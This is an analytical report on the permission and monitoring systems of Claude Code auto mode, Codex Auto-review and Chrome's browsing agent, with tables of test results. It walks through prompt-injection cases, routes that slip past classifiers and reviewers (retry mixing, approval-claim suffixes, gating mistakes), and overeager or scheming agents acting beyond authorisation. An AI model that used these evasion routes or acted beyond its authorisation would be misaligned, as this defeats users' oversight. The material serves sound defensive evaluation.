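When the agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so whatever they request looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, then checks each action the subagent takes. It also reviews the subagent's whole history at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

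### Precedence inside the classifier

Users and organisations can add their own rules to the classifier's built-in ones. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the order of precedence.

| Rule or signal | Effect | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| `hard_deny` | Blocks the action | Nothing else in the classifier |
| `soft_deny` | Blocks the action | A matching `allow` entry or an explicit request |
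| `allow` | Makes an exception to `soft_deny` | `hard_deny` |
| Explicit user intent | Lifts any remaining `soft_deny` | `hard_deny` |

A request counts as explicit only if the user describes the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. The classifier got this distinction wrong in many of the March misses.

The entries in these lists are sentences in ordinary language. No request or exception overrides a `hard_deny` entry, but the entry blocks an action only if the model classifies the action as falling under it. For anything that must never run, Anthropic recommends a static deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier.

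### How these limits loosen

An organisation can set classifier rules for all its employees. Employees cannot remove these rules, but they can add their own. Suppose Maya's company has a `soft_deny` entry against changing a database's structure outside an approved tool, and Maya adds an `allow` entry for her script. Her entry can override the company's because `allow` entries are exceptions to `soft_deny`. Anthropic describes the combined lists as "additive, not a hard policy boundary". To prevent this, the company would need a `hard_deny` entry, or a static deny rule if it wants ordinary code to enforce the ban.

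A user can also accidentally weaken the classifier by adding a deny rule. A custom list keeps the built-in entries only if it includes the text `"$defaults"`. A user who adds one `soft_deny` rule to their settings file without that text discards every built-in soft denial, including those for force-pushes and production deployments. The same mistake in `hard_deny` removes the built-in rule against sending data outside. Claude Code's settings dialog adds `"$defaults"` automatically with the first rule in each of these lists.

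Limits that a user sets in conversation can be lost. If Maya types "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction. Claude Code does not store her instruction as a rule, so the classifier has to find it by rereading the conversation at each check. In a long session, Claude Code compacts the conversation to save space, and if this removes Maya's message, the restriction no longer applies. An ask rule for `git push` would stay in effect after compaction.

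The classifier ignores `autoMode` settings stored in the project's folder, so a downloaded repository or a build step can't supply its own `allow` entries. A repository's settings can't switch a session into auto mode either. But the classifier still reads `CLAUDE.md`, which often comes with the repository. Anthropic gives the example of a restriction, "never force push", in that file. A stranger's file could also contain text written to make the classifier more lenient, so ignoring the project's settings blocks only the most direct way for a repository to influence the classifier.

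After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In the March design, a scripted run ended at that point because nobody was there to answer. Current versions refuse the action but let such a run continue, so the agent can try variants.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

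For its August article, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic gives the totals and the figures for the two outcomes in which the tester and the classifier disagreed. The figures for the two outcomes in which they agreed follow by subtraction.

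| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. In just six cases (0.6%), the classifier allowed a command that the tester refused.

The table also shows that a second check by these testers would have added little. If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also grew less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

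These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The substituted command may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than an overeager action, which stems from the user's request. The study did not report false alarms. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

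Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

However, users had chosen their own modes, and some choose according to risk. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and the comparison will make auto mode look better than it is.

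Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

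Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, so the retest on unseen attacks is better evidence that the changes will help against new ones.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In Codex's comparable Auto-review mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

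This result shows little about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models already resisted almost every attack without it. The average attack success rate in `bypassPermissions` mode was 0.09%, so auto mode could lower it by at most 0.09 percentage points. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August the researcher Rehberger published attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the risk is not zero.

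Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a helper program to download model files before running the tests. The helper program steals data, but the request looks like ordinary setup work, and he doubts any version of auto mode could catch it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

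### Ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode without an attacker. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work. The tasks were deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The user's aim was clear in each request, but the exact target or scope often was not. For each request, fixed rules determined which items the agent could touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something.

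| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The agent often made the unreviewed edits because it could not find the proper command. When `scancel`, which cancels cluster jobs, was missing, the agent directly edited the list of jobs in the project's `jobs.json` file. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier because developers can review them later through version control, but that review comes too late if editing the file immediately changes a live system.

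In this simulation, the project files represented the state of the cluster and storage. On many real clusters, editing a local list would not cancel a job, so the 51 unsafe edits may overstate how often this gap matters. The gap does matter for projects whose files control running infrastructure.

Those edits don't explain the 70.3% miss rate on the actions that the classifier did review. The misses include cases much like two that Anthropic had given as examples of what auto mode should stop, "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job". The classifier allowed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions. It was more likely to block commands with many targets than those that named one wrong target, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that it judges how sweeping a command looks instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. It often can't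 check, because Claude Code withholds the tool results that show who owns a job.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's examples came from its employees' ordinary work. They ran each request once, in April 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements. A model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

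Auto mode also made little difference to the share of tasks the agent completed safely, which was 32.8% in auto mode and 29.7% in `bypassPermissions` mode.

### Effects that the command does not show

Even the complete conversation may not reveal what a command will do. Suppose Maya asks the agent to remove old build files, and it proposes `make clean`. Depending on the project's `Makefile`, this could delete the `build` folder or the source code. A classifier that reads only the request and the command cannot distinguish these cases.

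*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then reads a short report of these effects alongside the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

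The test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command, but the code that the command ran was harmless. The table compares results for the same approving model when it was given different evidence.

| What the model reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
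| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the model a command's predicted effects made it better at stopping harmful commands, but it still blocked most of their safe counterparts. It could reliably tell harmful commands from safe ones only when it was given their actual effects.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks inside Claude Code. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the built-in classifier and in 6.9% when Caper made the decision instead. The classifier and Caper both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results compare the two procedures and do not reflect the model that Anthropic uses. On a second benchmark with more varied harms, such as leaked credentials and weakened security settings, Caper reduced the rate less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

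Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. If a command has to send a message or change a remote database, running it first would cause the effect that the classifier is supposed to judge. A program could also detect that it was being tested and delay its harm.

The report of effects brings back some of the risk that Anthropic avoided by removing tool results. It can include parts of files that the command changed, and an attacker could plant instructions in them. Caper tells its model to treat everything in the report as evidence and never as instructions, but Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against an attacker who targets the report.

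## Codex Auto-review: a second agent that approves steps outside the sandbox

Claude Code's auto mode sends most shell commands to a classifier before they run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands without review in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. Codex asks for approval when it needs to exceed those limits. In Auto-review, a mode OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent answers most of these requests in place of the user.

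OpenAI uses a second agent because the first has a conflicting job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main agent's training rewards finishing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action should run.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents. It found the most extensive safety controls in Codex, which combines policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests and an operating-system sandbox for three platforms. It did not test how well the controls work.

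### The boundary

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes. In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write` mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`). The network is off by default. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes all of the sandbox's limits.

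The operating system enforces the first two modes. On Linux, Codex uses seccomp filters and `bwrap`, a tool that restricts which files a program can reach. Programs that Codex starts inherit the same limits, so a test script can't write outside the workspace either. If Codex tries to cross the boundary without asking for approval, the operation fails.

Some folders stay read-only even inside the workspace. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists `.git`, which holds the project's version history, and `.agents` and `.codex`, which hold instructions and settings for agents. Even an ordinary `git commit` has to run outside the sandbox, because it writes to `.git`.

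### One request

Suppose Maya now uses Codex in `workspace-write` mode with Auto-review on, and asks it to update a library in her project.

1. Codex changes the library's version number in a project file. This edit is inside the workspace, so it needs no approval.
2. Codex needs to download the new version with `npm install`, but the sandbox blocks the network. It asks to run the command outside the sandbox.
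3. Codex's software sends the reviewer the exact request and a compact transcript of the session.
4. The reviewer considers what Maya asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects of the command. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.
5. The reviewer approves the command and gives a reason, and the command runs.

An approved command runs without the sandbox's protection. Packages that `npm install` downloads can include setup scripts, which would then run with Maya's privileges. The reviewer decides before those scripts reach her machine.

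Now suppose the library's instructions tell coding agents to upload the project's `.env` file for "diagnostics". Codex obeys and asks to run the upload, which the reviewer should deny. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex then receives the reason for the denial and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it should stop and ask Maya.

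### What the reviewer never judges

The table shows who or what decides on each kind of action when Auto-review is on.

| Action | What decides |
|---|---|
| Edit or delete a file in the workspace | The sandbox allows it |
| Run a local command that stays within the sandbox | The sandbox allows it |
| Run a command that a user's rule allows outside the sandbox | The rule allows it |
| Run any other command outside the sandbox | The reviewer |
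| Contact an unfamiliar network address | The reviewer |
| Edit a file outside the writable folders | The reviewer |
| Call an outside app or tool that requires approval | The reviewer |
| Open a new website in the agent's browser | The reviewer |
| Control a desktop application through Computer Use | The user approves the application |

The first two rows cover most of what a coding agent does, including some things Maya would want to prevent. If her `results` folder is in the workspace, Codex can delete it without review. She could recover any version she had committed from the read-only `.git` folder, but she would lose measurements she never committed. Codex could also edit the `jobs.json` file from Ji and colleagues' tests without review if it were in the workspace.

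According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on a practitioner's blog, the sandbox also lets commands read files anywhere on the machine in `workspace-write` mode. The reviewer's policy prohibits probing for credentials, but a command that runs inside the sandbox never reaches the reviewer, even if it reads a password file. The sandbox still helps because the command can't send the password anywhere without network access. If Codex later asks to contact an outside address, the reviewer may find the earlier read in the transcript and connect it to the request.

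The third row depends on how carefully people write rules. OpenAI's own deployment allows narrow commands such as `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). But Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

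Auto mode in Claude Code suspends broad rules of this kind. OpenAI instead advises users to avoid them, because they "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". It also advises users who get too many mundane requests to add a specific folder to the sandbox or write a narrow rule, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

Whether a call to an outside app needs approval depends on the user's settings and on labels the tool's developer supplies, such as one marking the tool as destructive. A tool that deletes records but lacks the right label could run without review, unless the user has set it to require approval.

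### A swap or an expansion

OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz and colleagues write that it "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". Both descriptions are accurate, but they compare Auto-review with different things.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the mode with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal deployment. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The table applies the same 10,000 actions to three other arrangements, assuming for simplicity that Codex would have proposed the same actions in each.

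| Arrangement | Run without a person | Wait for a person | Refused without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, no approvals | 9,280 | 0 | 720 |
| Sandbox, user approves | 9,280 | 720 | 0 |
| Sandbox, Auto-review | 9,993 | 0 | 7 |
| Full access | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The documentation concerns what Codex may do with someone's approval. The user could have approved any of the 720 requests, so the reviewer's 713 approvals allowed nothing that the user couldn't have allowed. Auto-review also leaves the sandbox's writable folders, network setting and protected paths unchanged. It can permit less than the user would, because its policy denies some actions that a user could have approved.

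In the research post, the number of actions Codex may take on its own rises from 9,280 to 9,993 with Auto-review, and all 713 additional actions took place outside the sandbox. By the definition used for static policies, this widens what the agent may do without a person.

OpenAI also defends Auto-review by comparing it with full access, which some users choose when they tire of prompts. For those users, Auto-review is a restriction because it restores the sandbox and refuses the seven actions. In the snapshot, Codex stopped for a person 3 times instead of 720, consistent with the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report.

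The size of the widening matters less than how many of the 713 actions a careful user would have refused. Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on requests that OpenAI employees had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. Some of the refusals, about 0.9% of the requests, may have been false alarms, and others may have caught a person's mistake. The test did not measure how often the reviewer approves something a person had refused.

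### How many dangerous requests it denied

OpenAI's real traffic contains few dangerous requests, so Trębacz and colleagues used existing and synthetic test sets to measure recall, the share of dangerous cases the reviewer catches. The miss rate is 100% minus recall.

| Test set | What it contains | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
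| Prompt injection, selected categories | Synthetic attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | The same, plus others such as destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard set | Whole runs, which count as caught if the reviewer would reject any action | 96.1% |

The 99.3% appears in the main results and the 90.2% in a footnote. Including the categories that the higher figure leaves out raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%, so the reviewer did much worse on those categories. Its recall on them would be about 81% if they made up half of the cases, and about 63% if they made up a quarter.

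Trębacz and colleagues reply that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the harm wasn't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, the true miss rate is lower than 9.8%, though they don't give a corrected figure. But someone whose data an attacker has altered might disagree about how serious the harm was.

The MonitoringBench result is hard to translate into a miss rate for single actions. For example, a reviewer with an independent 28% chance of rejecting each action would reject at least one in about 96% of ten-action runs, even though it would approve most actions. The rejection might also come after the harmful step.

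OpenAI's overeagerness cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, so OpenAI's results aren't directly comparable to auto mode's 17% miss rate. But both companies' results suggest that overeager actions are harder to catch than an attacker's attempt to steal data.

The reviewer in these tests was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI presumably accepted some loss of accuracy to make reviews faster and cheaper.

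### Reading the tool results

Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier so that text planted in them can't influence it. OpenAI includes relevant ones.

| Information | Codex's reviewer | Claude Code's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Relevant ones | All except read-only lookups |
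| Tool results | Relevant ones | No |
| Further facts | Can make read-only checks | Receives some that Claude Code collects, such as `git status` |

In the earlier example, Maya asks the agent to "cancel my job". Suppose the agent has already listed the cluster's jobs, and the list shows that the job it is trying to cancel belongs to Ben. Codex's reviewer can read that in the transcript and deny the cancellation, whereas Claude Code's classifier never receives the list.

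But anyone who controls a tool result can also send text to Codex's reviewer. If the `.env` attack included a note saying the user had authorised uploads to this address, the reviewer would receive that note too. In Ray's experiments with other models, a short suffix claiming prior approval sharply raised most judges' miss rates. The agent's visible messages pose a similar risk, because an agent misled by the attacker may repeat the false claim as its own explanation.

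Caper also gives its approving model shortened tool results. Wu and colleagues tell the model to treat these results only as evidence, and not to take the absence of a visible network or credential effect as proof of safety. These instructions may help, but the model still has to read the attacker's text to judge it.

The available tests don't settle which approach is safer. Anthropic's classifier did worse with the extra material, but another model with different instructions might not. Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded more often in Codex than in Claude Code, but the two had different main agents as well as different reviewers.

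### Who can limit the reviewer

A user can remove the reviewer by setting the approval policy to `never`. Codex then works within the sandbox without asking for approval. This is stricter than Auto-review if the sandbox is on, but with full access, nothing outside the model restrains Codex. A `granular` policy automatically rejects some categories of request and leaves the others for the reviewer.

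Under the reviewer's risk rules, as OpenAI describes them, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs enough authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The policy denies critical-risk actions outright. The reviewer judges the risk, so the ban on critical actions depends on a model's classification, as `hard_deny` does in Claude Code.

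Administrators can set requirements that users can't override, including which sandbox modes are available and who may review requests. OpenAI's own requirements allow only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, so an employee can't switch to full access. They also block pastebin.com, a text-sharing site that would be a convenient place to send stolen data. Ordinary software enforces these outer limits.

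An administrator can also replace the organisation-specific part of the reviewer's policy. Individual users can write a local policy, but the administrator's version takes precedence. OpenAI advises copying the whole default text before changing it, presumably because a short replacement could leave out prohibitions the user meant to keep.

### After a denial

Codex interrupts the current turn (its work on one user message) after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews of that turn. Without such a limit, Codex could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake, and denials would provide little protection. Claude Code also stops after three consecutive blocks, but in an interactive session it then asks the user about the action.

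Suppose the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each version of a harmful request. An agent that submitted three versions in a row would have about a 27% chance of getting at least one approved. Approving any other request resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixed in harmless requests could make nine attempts without triggering either limit, which would raise its chance of success to about 61%. Real attempts are not independent, since the same model reviews each one and may recognise a request it has just refused, but the example shows why the second limit is necessary.

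A review can also fail without producing a verdict. If Codex can't prepare the reviewer's input, run the review or interpret the answer, it refuses the action. The action also doesn't run after a timeout, but Codex tells the main agent that the timeout alone is not evidence of danger.

Maya can contest a denial. In the command-line version, she types `/approve` and chooses one of up to ten recent denials. Her approval covers only one retry of that exact action in the same context. By contrast, a user who answers prompts manually can approve a type of action for the whole session.

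The retry goes back to the reviewer with a marker that records Maya's approval. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. Codex therefore needs agreement from both Maya and the reviewer for a contested action, which is stricter than manual approval. Maya can still run the command herself, outside Codex.

### Mistakes and hidden intent

OpenAI found in its own testing that people and automated attacks could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues said in April that they were working on fixes but did not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. Any such guarantees have to come from the sandbox, and they don't cover commands that the reviewer has allowed to run outside it.

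They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model hides its aims while appearing to cooperate. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never judges it. For example, it could add a backdoor to Maya's code as an ordinary edit, and nothing would cross the sandbox boundary until Maya published the program herself.

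Caper's reviewer has instructions to look for commands that set up harm to occur during a later build or startup. Codex's reviewer might also recognise such a command, but only if it came up for approval. Trębacz and colleagues recommend other methods for dealing with hidden intent, including a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which Auto-review leaves out.

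### Changes since the release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed how users turn on Auto-review. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), an August post on the same practitioner's blog, reports that the command-line version gained an `--approve-for-me` option and lost `--full-auto`, which had set the sandbox and the approval policy together. With the new option, users choose the sandbox separately, which makes it clearer that the reviewer and the sandbox are different controls.

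In September, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, also listed the mode as "Approve for me" in the menu but still as Auto-review in the settings. Desktop app users have to enable it before they can select it. The guide repeats that changing the reviewer doesn't enlarge the sandbox, and the app warns that Auto-review can make mistakes.

The model behind the reviewer may also have changed. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI replaced the fixed name `gpt-5.4` in Codex's code with `codex-auto-review`, a label it manages through remote settings. This presumably lets OpenAI switch models without changing the published code. The recall figures describe GPT-5.4 in the spring and may not hold for a later reviewer.

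According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, the Linux sandbox also changed in version 0.150.0 and now refuses access when it can't determine whether its rules allow a path. Earlier versions allowed some of these accesses. Because they passed the sandbox, Codex would not have sent them to the reviewer either.

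## Chrome's browsing agent: one model that vetoes and one that admits new sites

Codex's reviewer can refuse a request or let a command run outside the sandbox. Google separates these two powers in Chrome's browsing agent. A model called the User Alignment Critic can veto any action the agent proposes, but it can't give the agent access to anything new. A separate gating function decides whether the agent may use a website that is new to the task. Parker (2025) describes both in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, written on behalf of Google's Chrome security team.

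Chrome's browsing agent, which Google calls auto browse, uses Gemini models to click, type and open pages in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to email and bank accounts. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reported in October that Google had enabled it for paying subscribers in India.

### How an agent moves data between sites

Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of a page's scheme (such as `https`), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script running on one origin cannot read data from another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, point out that an agent can itself move data between origins, because it reads a page, keeps the contents in its history and may later type them into a page from another origin.

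Google can't forbid this, because many tasks depend on it. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Google instead limits which sites can take part in a task and checks each action the agent takes on them.

### The critic

The planner is the model that reads web pages and proposes the next action. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that steers it to follow the user's instructions over anything on the page. Parker still considers the planner inherently vulnerable to prompt injection.

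The critic is a separate model, also built with Gemini. It checks each action the planner proposes before the browser carries it out, mainly to determine whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If not, the critic rejects the action and gives the planner feedback. The planner then tries something else, or returns control to the user after repeated failures.

The critic is a restrict-only monitor, because its approval doesn't exempt an action from the limits on sites or from the user's confirmation.

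The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Parker doesn't list the metadata's contents. If the metadata includes anything the planner wrote, such as text to enter in a form, an attacker who has manipulated the planner could still reach the critic indirectly.

Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier for the same reason, with a similar drawback. Suppose Maya asks for the best-reviewed kettle, and fake reviews lead the planner to choose a bad one. The critic has no access to the reviews, so the proposed purchase appears to match her request.

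### The sites an agent may use

Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session, called Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it can also click and type. If an origin is on neither list, the model receives nothing from it, even when it supplies a frame inside a page the agent is reading, as advertisers often do.

Information can therefore flow only from sites the agent may read to sites it may write to. If it may read *n* sites and write to *m* of them, there are *m* × (*n* − 1) routes from one site to another. With five readable sites, there are 4 routes if only one is writable and 20 if all five are.

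The planner can propose a new site, but only the gating function can add it to the list. Each approval widens what the agent may do, and the agent can return to that site without asking again. Progent needs a solver to recognise when a change widens the agent's permissions, whereas Chrome only has to check whether the site is already on the list.

The gating function isn't exposed to untrusted web content either. When the planner tries to open a new site, or a page automatically sends the browser to one, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. Google uses a similar model in both roles, but a mistaken approval has different consequences in each.

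Even opening a page can leak data, because the URL can contain it. A misled planner could add Maya's home address to the end of a link to the attacker's site, and the attacker would receive it as soon as the browser requested the page. When the model writes a URL itself, ordinary code therefore allows only known, public URLs.

A further classifier does read the pages, checking each one for prompt injection while the planner is working. It can stop actions based on content it flags. An attacker can try to fool this classifier, but its approval doesn't give the agent any new permissions. In Google's design, the models that read untrusted pages can only propose or block actions, and the model that admits new sites doesn't read those pages.

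### Buying a kettle

Suppose Maya is reading a review site and asks the agent to buy the kettle the site recommends. Under the full design, the two sets might change as follows.

| Step | Who or what decides | Read-only set | Read-writable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya shares the review page with the agent | Maya | Review site | Empty |
| The planner proposes opening a shop's website | Gating function | Review site | Shop |
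| The planner proposes clicking "Add to cart" | Critic | Review site | Shop |
| The shop sends the browser to a payment site | Gating function | Review site | Shop, payment site |
| The agent needs to pay | Maya | Review site | Shop, payment site |

Suppose a planted review contains an instruction to add a costly warranty, and the critic mistakenly approves this as part of the purchase. The warranty goes into the cart, but Maya can still notice it before she pays. The critic's mistake permits only one action, on a site that the gating function has already admitted.

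A mistake by the gating function lasts longer. The planted review might instead offer a discount code at `kettle-coupons.example`, a site the attacker controls. The gating function's input includes Maya's shopping task, so it classifies the coupon site as relevant and adds it to the read-writable set. The agent can then read further instructions there and type into the attacker's forms for the rest of the task.

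For Maya's home address to leak through such a form, the critic must also approve the typing. If the gating function and the critic each let through 10% of such attempts independently, 1% would get past both. But they are similar models with similarly limited information, so a story that works on one may well work on the other, and as many as 10% of attempts could then get past both.

Wrong refusals mostly cause delays. If the critic rejects "Add to cart", the planner has to find another way or hand the task back. If the gating function rejects the payment site, Maya has to finish the purchase herself.

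Parker says that Google's first version "just tracks the read-writeable set", so it had no list of sites that the agent could read but not change. In the kettle task, if the agent could write to all three sites, the number of routes would rise from four to six. Both new routes lead to the review site, where a planted review could tell the agent to post Maya's address as a public comment. A read-only set would stop the agent from typing there at all, but the first version would have to rely on the planner, the injection classifier and the critic to prevent the leak.

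### When Chrome asks the user

Parker lists three occasions on which Maya has to approve a step.

- The agent wants to open a sensitive site, such as one for banking or medical records. Ordinary code checks the address against a list.
- The agent wants to sign in to a site with a password that Chrome has saved. The model has no direct access to the password.
- The agent is about to pay, send a message or do something else of consequence. It will "try to pause" and either ask permission or have Maya complete the step.

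The last of these is less certain than the other two, because a model may have to recognise that an action is consequential. For example, the agent typing Maya's address into the coupon site's form may not look like a payment or a message.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's August post for business customers, uses firmer language, describing Chrome as "requiring explicit human approval before any high-stakes action is committed". It doesn't say whether Google has changed how Chrome recognises such actions.

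The August post confirms that auto browse uses the critic and that Google limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, but it doesn't mention the read-only set. It adds that Chrome's history now labels pages the agent visited in the background, and that an agent can access only data that the employee using it is authorised to see.

### What the browser enforces

The browser's part of the gate is public in the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. In the June 2026 code, the browser runs these checks when an agent's tab is about to move to another page.

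| Check, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| The organisation's policy lists the address | Proceeds or stops, as the policy specifies |
| Chrome's own static list covers the move | Proceeds or stops, as the list specifies |
| The new page has the same origin as the current one | Proceeds |
| The site is on the sensitive list | Asks the user, unless she has already approved it in this task |
| The task has already admitted the site | Proceeds |
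| The site is new | Depends on the settings |

The first five checks don't use a model. If an organisation has allowed a site, the checks end there, so the later prompt for sensitive sites doesn't appear at this stage. An administrator who allows a bank's address to save employees time therefore also removes that safeguard.

Before the agent acts on a page, Chromium also applies fixed rules that refuse some pages. These include sites flagged by Google's Safe Browsing service, sites identified only by a numerical address, and domains that resemble well-known ones. The last rule helps because the gating function has no access to a page's content and so can't tell whether a plausible name belongs to a fake shop.

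Chromium's tests check that the agent can't get around the static list through a redirect, and that a new task doesn't inherit sites admitted during an earlier one. If Maya pauses the task and takes over, she can open a blocked site herself, because the list applies only to the agent.

For a new site, the browser can ask Google's server or the user for a decision. If the answer is no, or an error prevents an answer, the browser blocks the navigation, so this check fails closed. The check for sensitive sites can fail open, because if the browser can't start it, the code treats the site as not sensitive and continues with the remaining checks.

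The check on new sites is off by default in Chromium, so a move to a new site that no list covers goes ahead. Google can change this setting remotely for some or all users, so the default doesn't show how Chrome behaves for any particular person. The code also has a trial mode in which, according to a comment in Chromium, the browser asks the server for a verdict but only logs the response.

Also by default, when the planner itself asks to open a site, the browser adds that site to the task's admitted list before running the action. In a Chromium test from December 2025, the agent opens `bar.com` directly, moves to a page on `foo.com` and clicks a link back to `bar.com`. The test is set up to refuse `bar.com` if the browser asks for approval, but the click succeeds because `bar.com` is already on the list and the browser doesn't ask.

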